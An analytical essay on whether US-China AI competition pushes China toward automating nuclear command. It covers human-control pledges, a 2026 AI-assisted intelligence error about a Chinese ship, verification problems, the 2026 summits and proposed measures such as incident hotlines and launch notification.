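The Pentagon also plans to connect nuclear command to its other networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes JADC2, the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all the services. The strategy has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and AI matters most in the second, where it analyses incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Integrating nuclear command, control and communications is one of the strategy's five priorities. In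 2025 government auditors were still urging the Pentagon to create a framework for measuring progress on the version that includes allies, so the plan is probably far from complete. But a Chinese planner who reads it has good reason to wonder whether software bought for a conventional war will also inform American nuclear decisions.

Conventional forces have adopted AI much faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" military. It covers everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that American forces first used AI to select targets on a large scale in this year's war with Iran. A Pentagon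 official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Four days would be too short to test a missile warning system properly, though it may be enough for an office assistant.

### American policy on human control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means the promise also covers the analysis that reaches the president. But "critical" is open to interpretation, and an official could argue that using software to sort satellite images isn't a critical action.

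Every administration since 1994 had set out its nuclear policy in such a review, but President Trump decided to skip it in his second term. Mennesson and Harjani, writing in October 2025 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, found it unclear how far even his first-term review still applied. Cotton repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word in his March 2025 testimony, so it outlasted the change of president at least for a time. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan concentrates on winning the AI race and doesn't discuss nuclear command. Saalman thinks American policy may be changing but finds this hard to judge without a new review. The 2022 promise is still the clearest American statement on the subject, though the administration that made it has left office.

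The rule for conventional weapons is looser. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and deliberately avoids the phrase "in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who helped draft it, argues that the phrase wrongly implies somebody supervises a weapon continuously until it hits. The nuclear and conventional standards will be hard to keep separate on a network that carries both kinds of information.

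### American AI as a threat to Chinese missiles

Chinese military researchers fear that American AI will help find and destroy China's missiles, according to a *New York Times* review of their studies. There is much less evidence that this fear has changed China's nuclear command. The known Chinese proposals mostly concern protecting the weapons by hardening silos, deceiving sensors or building more missiles. No published work identifies a decision to automate nuclear command because of American AI.

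China's interest in launching on warning dates from at least 2013, which also suggests that AI was not the original cause. AI may since have made the warning system seem more urgent.

Some American analysts have a similar fear about their own forces. Saalman describes a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The report warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could expose American missile submarines, and suggested exploring road-mobile intercontinental missiles, which China already has. The report isn't American policy, but it illustrates that a country can respond to this threat by changing its weapons without automating the launch decision.

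Chinese officers also worry about how AI could change American behaviour. Three researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad, because it would have less to lose. When Google loosened its restrictions on military AI in 2025, an official social media account of the Chinese military warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". This criticism is partly propaganda, since the Chinese military is also pursuing autonomous weapons.

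### What China copies

American systems feature prominently in Chinese technical papers. Saalman finds them in work from the Academy of Military Science, the National University of Defense Technology, the state electronics company CETC, and leading civilian universities. The papers cover American research on drone swarms, generative AI, teams of people and machines, and AI in robots. They also summarise Western reports on how well AI detects, tracks and targets, and influence which capabilities Chinese researchers try to match or counter.

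Chinese papers that draw on American sources can repeat American exaggerations. If an American contractor advertises software that finds missile trucks in seconds, a Chinese researcher may report the claim as an existing capability, and his superiors may then ask for something to match it. The papers also repeat American caution, since they cite statements on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. If China copied current American nuclear practice, it would use AI for maintenance and planning, and perhaps later for warning, but a person would still make the decision.

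The war with Iran provides the most direct evidence of copying. In April, Liu (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the Chinese military's mouthpiece had urged the armed forces to speed up their use of AI. The commentary cited the American and Israeli campaign and said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point". However, it was a press commentary on conventional war, not an order.

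The same war offered reasons for caution. In late February an American missile struck an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder, investigators found that an analyst's note had been overlooked and that military systems had failed to exchange data. A Chinese officer could conclude either that targeting needs more AI to connect such systems, or that the Americans were choosing targets faster than they could check them.

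*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, communications, intelligence and targeting. These requests are more recent and far more numerous than the 2020 contracts in Saalman's survey. They show what the military wanted to buy, but not whether companies delivered systems that worked. Because the study covers the whole military, it provides little evidence about whether Chinese nuclear units are copying American ones.

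### What "intelligentised" warfare means

The Chinese military's term for its AI ambitions is "intelligentisation". In 2020 Xi described modernisation as a process of mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation. Mechanisation means getting modern weapons in large numbers, and informatisation means connecting them so that they produce and share data. Intelligentisation means using AI to manage that data and automate some of the weapons. For example, once a brigade has good tanks, informatisation lets each tank report its position and fuel to headquarters, and intelligentisation adds software that uses these reports to suggest where each tank should go.

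Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future war in Chinese doctrine. In March 2025 Xi told military delegates to "accelerate the development of new quality combat power", which one general said includes AI and big data. In July 2026 Xi chaired a meeting on military uses of AI. His personal interest gives officers in every service a reason to promote AI projects, whether or not those projects were inspired by an American programme.

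The best guide to what China's military writes about AI is a March 2026 RAND report, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. They found that most of the research concerned kill chains, including work on recognising targets, predicting what an enemy drone will do, planning strikes and coordinating swarms.

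Two authors from an air defence brigade described an "order dispatch" system that resembles a delivery app. Headquarters publishes a list of targets without deciding which weapon will strike each one. Software then estimates how much damage each available weapon would do, assigns the jobs and coordinates the fire. They wanted the process to end with the system "autonomously closing the kill chain". The article is about conventional strikes, but if a nuclear force used such a system, software would choose each weapon's target as well as relay orders.

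Wang and colleagues found a wide gap between what is written about military AI and how it is used. Army, navy and air force units have reported using AI to run warehouses, but the researchers found no evidence of concrete applications for speeding up combat decisions, just conceptual discussion. They think existing AI is well suited to spotting and classifying targets but lacks the understanding of the world that complex tactical decisions require. AI has improved greatly since that assessment in late 2025, so the technical limits are probably weaker now.

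They also found little military writing on the danger that AI could escalate a conflict. They suggest that officers may not be interested in the problem, may discuss it only in classified journals, or may leave it to civilians. They may also have missed a debate among nuclear officers, because none of the 16 journals they reviewed is the Rocket Force's own. Still, a military that writes far more about speed than about escalation is likely to ask its engineers for faster systems.

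### Fear of deciding too slowly

Chinese officers often describe war as a contest to complete the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) before the enemy does. Wang and colleagues quote Major General Zeng Haiqing, who wrote that intelligent systems could shorten this loop and achieve "instant kills".

Competition with the United States can speed up automation in a conventional battle. Suppose a Chinese missile battery needs eight minutes to find and fire at an American launcher, and the American crew needs five minutes to do the same to the battery, so the Americans fire first. If China cuts its time to four minutes, China fires first, and the Americans have a reason to get down to three. Each side can keep removing human checks to save time without either gaining a lasting advantage.

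Nuclear retaliation works differently because China's time to respond depends on how long the warheads take to arrive. A missile from Montana takes about 30 minutes to reach China whether the president spent 20 minutes or 90 seconds deciding to launch it. Chinese leaders would still have the 14 minutes to decide that they had in the earlier timeline. An American system that speeds up launch decisions therefore gives China no direct reason to let a machine order retaliation.

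A faster American decision could still hurt China because it would help American forces strike missile trucks before they moved. It could also deprive Beijing of warning before a launch, since leaders who deliberate for a day may leave signs that Chinese intelligence can notice, such as unusual meetings or messages. Both problems give China a reason to disperse its missiles early in a crisis, but automating the launch decision would not solve either of them.

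More than 1,300 AI workers have called for the United States to slow AI development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, opponents, including some in the Trump administration, responded by asking "What about China?" They fear losing what they believe is a lead of roughly six months. The same argument is as persuasive in Beijing, where an officer who wants another round of testing can expect to hear it made about the United States.

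Secrecy makes the problem worse. In an RSIS commentary, Mennesson and Harjani point out that neither country's recent AI policy discusses nuclear command. They can't tell whether the omission is due to inattention or a deliberate attempt to keep an advantage. They argue that competition encourages both governments to neglect strategic stability. A planner who doesn't know how fast the other side's system is will probably assume it is faster than his own.

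Pressure to act faster is most likely to reach China's nuclear forces through its conventional ones, because the Rocket Force runs both kinds of missile on the same command network. If conventional brigades adopt software that assigns targets in seconds, nuclear brigades may receive a version of it because it is already available. Officers who transfer between brigades will also bring their habits with them. This could happen without Xi deciding to automate nuclear command, though there is no public evidence that it has.

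### The false report about a Chinese ship

The United States has already had a serious accident with AI-assisted intelligence, the false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. Schuler summarises how the error spread, drawing on the CNN account by Lillis and Cohen:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
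2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. The military began preparing an interception. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

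One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

The incident did not involve nuclear command. The supposed nuclear components were cargo, and no published account suggests that either country changed the readiness of its nuclear forces. Biddle argues that the incident could have led to human extinction, but for that to happen, the boarding would have had to start a fight that escalated to war and then to nuclear war. Boarding the ship would still have been dangerous, because the Chinese crew or a nearby warship might have resisted.

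Using AI for the write-up probably saved the analyst about an hour, but it also removed a useful check. Someone writing a report by hand must set out the evidence for each claim, and may notice that a cargo list doesn't support the conclusion. Here the second use of AI put the first one's mistake into a familiar, official-looking format. CNN reported that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

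The incident gives Beijing reason to worry about American mistakes as well as American skill. A Chinese leader can't deter an attack that an American commander orders because he mistakenly believes a cargo exists. The Chinese leader could keep his forces more ready, which would leave both sides less time to correct errors. Or he could insist on a way to reach Washington quickly and ask what is going on, which would help more in a case like this one.

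### Chips, data and trust

Stanciuc reports that in mid-November 2026 a US commission said China's military was seeking the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the leading American maker of processors that train and run large AI models. The finding implies that Chinese alternatives are not good enough, or not plentiful enough, for everything the military wants to do. It doesn't show how many chips the military has obtained or whether it wants them for nuclear command.

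Export controls on advanced chips may slow China's search for American ships while hardly affecting its missile-warning software. Supporters of the controls argue that China can't build the best military AI without the best chips. This argument is reasonable for work that needs enormous computing power, such as training a leading language model or searching satellite images of the whole Pacific for American ships every day. It is much weaker for missile warning, because a program that sorts infrared signals can be small, and Chinese engineers could probably train one on chips made in China.

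Critics of the controls disagree about how well they work. Some doubt that they work at all, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a matter of ongoing dispute in Washington. Others think they work well enough to frighten Beijing. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to stay ahead in AI, they will also expect it to get better at finding their missiles, and they may build more weapons or plan to launch earlier. Jacob Stokes's remark that the American chip lead adds to Chinese worries supports this second criticism.

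The argument that US chip controls add to China's insecurity is plausible but easy to overstate. Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, after China had begun building its new silo fields, so they can't explain the start of the buildup. Lifting them might not reassure Beijing, because American forces would still have the chips. It would also give China a better chance of tracking American submarines, which would worry Washington. The controls probably do little to slow the automation of nuclear command and add somewhat to the fear behind it. Whether they are worthwhile depends mostly on their effects in other areas.

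A lack of combat data may be a harder problem than chips. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data to train software on. Wang and colleagues found that military researchers complain about a shortage of real data, especially for underwater and air combat. The researchers propose collecting more from exercises, generating artificial data, and designing programs that need fewer examples. The problem is most extreme for nuclear war, because no exercise can show how sensors and people would behave during a real attack.

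The other obstacle is that the military doubts its own officers. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. AI could do some of the assessment for such officers, but an officer who can't judge a situation without software will find it hard to notice when the software's assessment is wrong. Military writers want more training for this reason, and one of them, Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, stresses that AI models can't take responsibility for what they do.

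Armed forces can also cope with fast-moving battles through "mission command", in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them choose how. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) finds that the Chinese military expects future war to make growing demands on human decision-makers. Mission command would ease the load on senior commanders, but it requires them to trust their subordinates. Xi's purges suggest that he has little of that trust. Software lets him handle more decisions at headquarters without delegating authority, so distrust could speed up automation in the staffs around him while making him reluctant to automate the launch itself.

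Wang and colleagues found no military articles on how to make AI politically reliable, which is surprising given how much the party worries about loyalty. They suggest that the military may assume any AI it uses already meets the party's requirements. If so, Chinese leaders may be checking the AI their military uses far less carefully than they check their generals.

### Would China automate anyway?

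China might be automating simply because computers save work, or because Xi wants a modern military. The warehouse software is good evidence for this, since an American threat to missile trucks doesn't explain why a provincial supply depot uses AI to track spare parts. Logistics is also the area where Wang and colleagues found the most reports of actual use. They conclude that the Chinese military focuses on much the same uses of AI as other armed forces, so countries with very different enemies seem to be buying similar things. The missile force's command network also supports this explanation, since work on it began in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was the main threat.

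However, Xi's idea of a modern military is hard to separate from competition. The military's most ambitious goal is to match or surpass American forces by mid-century. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, writes of opening "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". Chinese strategists see AI as a rare chance to leap ahead of the United States, which would make little sense unless they were comparing the two militaries. Even efficiency is partly relative, since a staff that takes an hour to plan a strike is slow only if somebody else can do it in ten minutes.

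Whether competition speeds up automation therefore depends on the kind of work. China would probably automate supply, maintenance and routine planning even if the United States abandoned military AI. Competition almost certainly speeds up work on conventional kill chains, because Chinese officers cite American operations as a reason to hurry. In missile warning, the pressure to automate has come from American weapons for longer than from American AI, though AI may now be adding to it.

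Competition gives China much less reason to automate the launch decision. Automating it would save Xi only a few minutes, so efficiency doesn't justify it. It also wouldn't make China's forces more like America's as long as the United States keeps a person in charge of its own launches. If Beijing came to believe that Washington had secretly removed human control, imitating the United States could become a reason to automate.

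## What are the promises of human control worth?

Neither China nor the United States can see inside the other's nuclear command system, so a leader who suspects that the other side has automated its launch decisions has little besides public promises to reassure him. The clearest promise dates from November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", though it probably covers less than most readers would assume.

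### From broad wording to narrow, and back

China's official language on human control was broad at first. Saalman traces it to 2021, when China called at the United Nations for human control of "relevant weapon systems". The phrase doesn't mention nuclear weapons or specify which systems are relevant. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative emphasised responsible behaviour in developing military AI.

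The United States wanted a more specific commitment. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Gordon Chang, China rejected an American proposal there to keep AI out of launch decisions. Six months later Xi accepted the sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. China may have refused in May as much because of the setting as because of the proposal itself, since diplomats in Geneva could hardly commit Xi on nuclear command.

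China has mostly kept away from international declarations on military AI. It is not among the 63 countries that Saalman counts as endorsing the 2024 *Blueprint for Action*, which came out of a series of summits on responsible military AI. She writes that China also didn't endorse the 2023 *Call to Action*, though press reports at the time listed it as a supporter. China also stayed out of a separate political declaration that the US government promoted.

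In 2024, at UN talks on conventional weapons, China argued that sorting autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones requires a legal instrument. A government could sincerely hold that view, since voluntary declarations are not legally binding, or it could use the argument to put off any commitment until a treaty is agreed, which may never happen.

In its November 2025 arms control white paper, the Chinese government returned to the phrase "relevant weapon systems". Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. The white paper also describes the government's efforts to build up "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response".

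In one respect, though, the older phrase may be broader. The 2024 sentence concerns a single decision, while human control of a weapon system could cover everything a missile does up to launch, if China counts its nuclear missiles as relevant weapon systems. The paper may also use a general phrase because it deals with many kinds of weapon. If Chinese officials refused to repeat the 2024 sentence when asked, that would be a much clearer sign of retreat.

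### One function out of five

Of the five functions that a state can automate separately, the 2024 statement covers only the decision. A government could keep its word and still automate a great deal:

- **Sensing.** Software could raise the alarm without an analyst.
- **Assessing.** Software could merge satellite and radar data and give the leader a single probability of attack.
- **Deciding.** A person has to choose whether to use nuclear weapons, but software could write the list of options and recommend one.
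- **Transmitting.** Software could route the order, and even choose which surviving headquarters takes over when another stops responding.
- **Executing.** Software could unlock and fire the missiles once the order arrived.

Even the meaning of "decision" is open to argument. If Xi switched on a system like the Soviet Perimeter in a crisis, American officials would say that a machine was making the decision, but Chinese officials could reply that Xi had made it when he switched the system on. Lowther and McGiffin could defend their American "dead hand" in the same way, since the president would have chosen the responses in advance.

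The statement also leaves open which human has to be in control. A submarine captain with advance authority to launch could count, and so could a duty officer in a bunker. It is also unclear how much of the decision a person has to make. If Xi approved retaliation and software picked the cities, the two governments could disagree about whether China had kept the promise. The American promise of 2022 goes further, because it covers the actions that inform and execute a president's decision.

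Saalman sees a further problem with missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The United States requires only "human judgement" for conventional weapons, a looser rule than for nuclear ones. If China made the same distinction, software could have a larger role whenever a DF-26 carried a conventional warhead. American officers watching the launch on radar couldn't tell whether the crew had followed the nuclear or the conventional rule.

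### How much the 2024 statement matters

Xi's word carries unusual weight inside China's military, where contradicting him is dangerous. Engineers have won praise for removing delays from the command system, but an officer who wanted to keep a slow safeguard could cite the statement in its defence. This would work only if his superiors thought the promise covered more than the final decision.

The statement also gives diplomats a starting point for further talks, and they have few others. AsiaOne notes that Saalman considers it an important point of agreement, even though both countries show signs of using more AI in and around their nuclear forces. It would also make cheating riskier, because if American intelligence found an automated trigger in China, Washington could show other governments that Xi had broken a public promise.

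Neither government has published a definition of human control or offered a way to verify it. No official follow-up to the 2024 sentence was publicly known by November 2026. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

A promise that is easy to make is weak evidence of a country's plans. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that China is planning automated retaliation. If China has no such plan, it would almost certainly agree to the sentence, say with a 95% chance. If China does have such a plan, there might still be an 80% chance that it would agree, to hide the plan. Xi's agreement should then lower the analyst's estimate only from 5% to about 4.2%.

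The analyst would learn much more from a step that China would be unlikely to take if it were hiding something. Suppose China would let foreign officers watch a nuclear command exercise half the time if it had nothing to hide, but only 5% of the time if it did. An invitation would then lower the analyst's estimate of the chance that China is hiding something from the earlier 5% to about 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the analyst should care less about how solemn a promise is than about whether a cheat would make it too.

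China's promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is weaker evidence of what it will do than its interests are. Xi has good reasons not to automate the launch decision. But if he came to believe that the United States could kill him before he gave an order, those reasons would weaken, and the promise probably wouldn't stop him from automating the decision.

### Why nobody can check

Arms control inspectors have traditionally counted objects. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted the warheads on a missile they had chosen, until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. The treaty expired in February 2026. An extra missile field is hard to hide because silos take months to build and satellites can see them. But an operator would need only a few minutes to install a program that launches missiles, and could do it after the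 inspectors left.

If China let inspectors in anyway, they could read the program and record its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single character. A matching fingerprint on the next visit would show that the file was the same, but not that this computer sends the real orders or that there is no second computer in another tunnel. If the program contained a neural network, the inspectors couldn't tell even from an authentic copy how it would behave on the first day of a war.

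The inspectors would also learn things that no nuclear power wants a rival to know. Someone who has studied the software that authenticates launch orders is in a good position to forge an order or block a real one. The United States would refuse such an inspection for the same reason.

Much of human control depends on procedures outside the software. One leader might have 14 minutes and see each sensor's readings, while another using the same program might have one minute and see only a percentage. China could describe its procedures, or demonstrate them in an exercise, and then follow different ones in wartime.

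China has its own reasons for secrecy. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. Militarily, a smaller force depends more on the enemy's ignorance. An attacker who didn't know which of China's 320 new silos were armed would need 640 warheads to aim two at each. If China revealed which 150 or so were armed, about 300 would be enough.

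The United States has less to lose from openness of this kind. More than half of its deployed warheads are on submarines, and an inspector who counts the warheads in port learns nothing about where the submarines will be a month later.

This is a good argument for hiding locations, radio frequencies and codes, but a much weaker one for hiding rules. An attacker gains little from learning that a person must approve every Chinese launch. Beijing may still prefer to be vague, because an enemy who can't rule out automatic retaliation has one more reason not to strike. The argument based on the arsenal's size will also become less convincing as the arsenal grows.

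Saalman suggests starting instead with technical journals, industry reports and the press, which reveal more about what AI does in each country's weapons than official policies do, and are more equally open about both countries. Officials could compare particular functions, such as recognising a missile in satellite data, without showing each other any code.

### The talks of 2026

Older arrangements for managing nuclear risk have been failing. New START has expired, and Perry World House notes that the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. Talks on AI have gone better. *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国*, an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), reports that the United States and China agreed to open an official dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in May. It also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in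 June that China was willing to talk about AI only because the United States was ahead.

Xi visited Washington in September. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account of the results, which included a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

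The visit also produced a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to China's Foreign Ministry, as cited in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Huizhong Wu, Associated Press, 2026). The memorandum could matter more for nuclear command than the AI channel, which seems to be meant for advanced models in general.

Bessent gave more detail about the AI talks on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". "Judgment" is the looser of the two American terms, though he was probably not thinking of nuclear weapons. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither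 government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

On 19 November, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point joint declaration. In the last point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). They set no date for the dialogue and made no arms control commitments. The declaration doesn't mention AI.

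In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) is scathing about the document and points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted its line about nuclear war 41 years earlier. China endorsed the same line in 2022, with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. The promise of a dialogue is more interesting because China has long avoided one. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the reaffirmation but told Renshaw and Hunnicutt that "we need much more than rhetoric".

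Xi met Trump separately that day and said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua mentions no discussion of nuclear command. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, and Trump spoke against global AI regulation at the summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but nothing in the Chinese account supports this.

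The leaders therefore dealt with nuclear risk in one document and human control of AI in a separate conversation. No published account shows that they discussed the two together, though they may have done so in private. Xi's wording in Shenzhen was the broadest yet, but it is harder to tell whether someone has broken a promise about all AI than one about nuclear launches, because nobody has said what would count as a breach.

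The new nuclear dialogue could take up the question, but Russia's presence would complicate the discussion. Russia inherited Perimeter from the Soviet Union, so a joint promise that only national leaders may decide on nuclear use could require Putin to explain what became of the system. China and the United States could settle on such wording more easily without Russia, and they have chances to do so. They agreed in Shenzhen to write an action plan for "strategic stability", and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami.

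Bureaucratic differences are a smaller obstacle to talks. AsiaOne reports that China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons and missiles, while Washington divides its national security policy on AI among several agencies. Chinese diplomats who want to discuss AI in nuclear command might therefore meet American officials who are responsible for AI or nuclear weapons, but not both.

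### What the two governments could trade

The most specific proposals come from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published their proposals through Brookings in September 2026 as *Advancing human control of military AI*. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

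Perry World House argues in its November paper that the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than either subject alone. It is starting a project to find measures that Beijing and different kinds of American leader might accept. It rejects the objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, arguing that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would still be relevant in several years. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command than for the rest of the military, because the Pentagon recently put a new commercial model into service within four days.

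The paper also argues that the technology's commercial origins are an advantage. Companies have already published some of their standards and testing practices, so an agreement could refer to those without exposing secret military programmes.

The table covers Sisson and Jiang's main ideas and two measures from the older tradition of nuclear arms control, launch notification and exchanges on false alarms.

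| Measure | Incentive to automate that it would reduce | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference with nuclear command networks | Fear that leaders will lose contact with their missiles | Cyberattacks on a network that also directs China's conventional missiles | Attacks on American satellites and networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces |
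| Hotline for AI incidents | Fear of having to answer an apparent attack at machine speed | The ability to keep its AI failures quiet | The leadership's control over every contact with a rival in a crisis |
| Notification of missile launches | Pressure to classify every launch within seconds | Secrecy about the timing of tests | The same secrecy, which it values more |
| Shared definition of human control | Suspicion that the other side has already automated | Freedom to apply looser rules on networks that carry both kinds of order | Silence about who decides and what the software does |
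| Exchanges on false alarms | Too much trust in automated assessment | Some classified details of its own errors | The appearance that its warning system doesn't make any |

The ban on interference would cover only attacks that no human has ordered. According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Jiang would forbid AI to attack such systems autonomously. Either rule would help prevent an accident, but a president could still order a deliberate attack, which is what Chinese planners fear most.

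A complete ban would deal with that fear, but Washington would find it much harder to accept, because in a war over Taiwan American forces would have to leave the Rocket Force's shared network alone while China used it to direct conventional missiles at their ships. China could make the bargain fairer by moving its nuclear units to a separate network, but that would cost money and might show the Americans where to look. Spying would remain a problem either way, because an intruder who is only reading a network looks much like one preparing to disable it.

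Jiang's hotline would let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A leader with 14 minutes would need a quick answer, and the record of existing lines is discouraging. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, Chinese officials didn't answer American calls. AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

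China could shorten the delay without giving junior officers much power if its leaders approved a few standard messages in advance, such as "this was not authorised and we are investigating", and let a duty officer send one immediately. The receiving side would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since an attacker could send the same one to gain time. A hotline would be most useful in slower incidents like the one involving the Chinese ship.

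In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, and to announce some missile launches beforehand. China gave three countries advance notice of its submarine test in July 2026, so it is already familiar with the idea.

In the earlier example of a warning sensor, only 9% of the alarms came from real attacks. If advance notice let officers dismiss nine in ten false alarms, about half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice the gain would be smaller, because nobody can give notice of a faulty chip or sunlight reflecting off a cloud. An attacker could also disguise a first strike as an announced test, though announcing one missile would do little to disguise the hundreds needed for a disarming strike.

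Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The definition would need to settle the questions that the 2024 statement leaves open. It might require a national leader to make a fresh decision after the warning arrives, with access to each sensor's separate readings, and forbid any launch if the leader doesn't answer. The last condition would rule out a system like Perimeter. If either government rejected that condition, the other would learn something even without inspections.

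Exchanges on false alarms would probably be the easiest to begin. American officials have released a good deal about the failures of 1979 and 1980, and Chinese researchers have published work on false alarms from infrared satellites. Specialists could start with those cases without mentioning any system now in service. The exchanges would address how software and officers assess a warning, which the 2024 statement doesn't cover.
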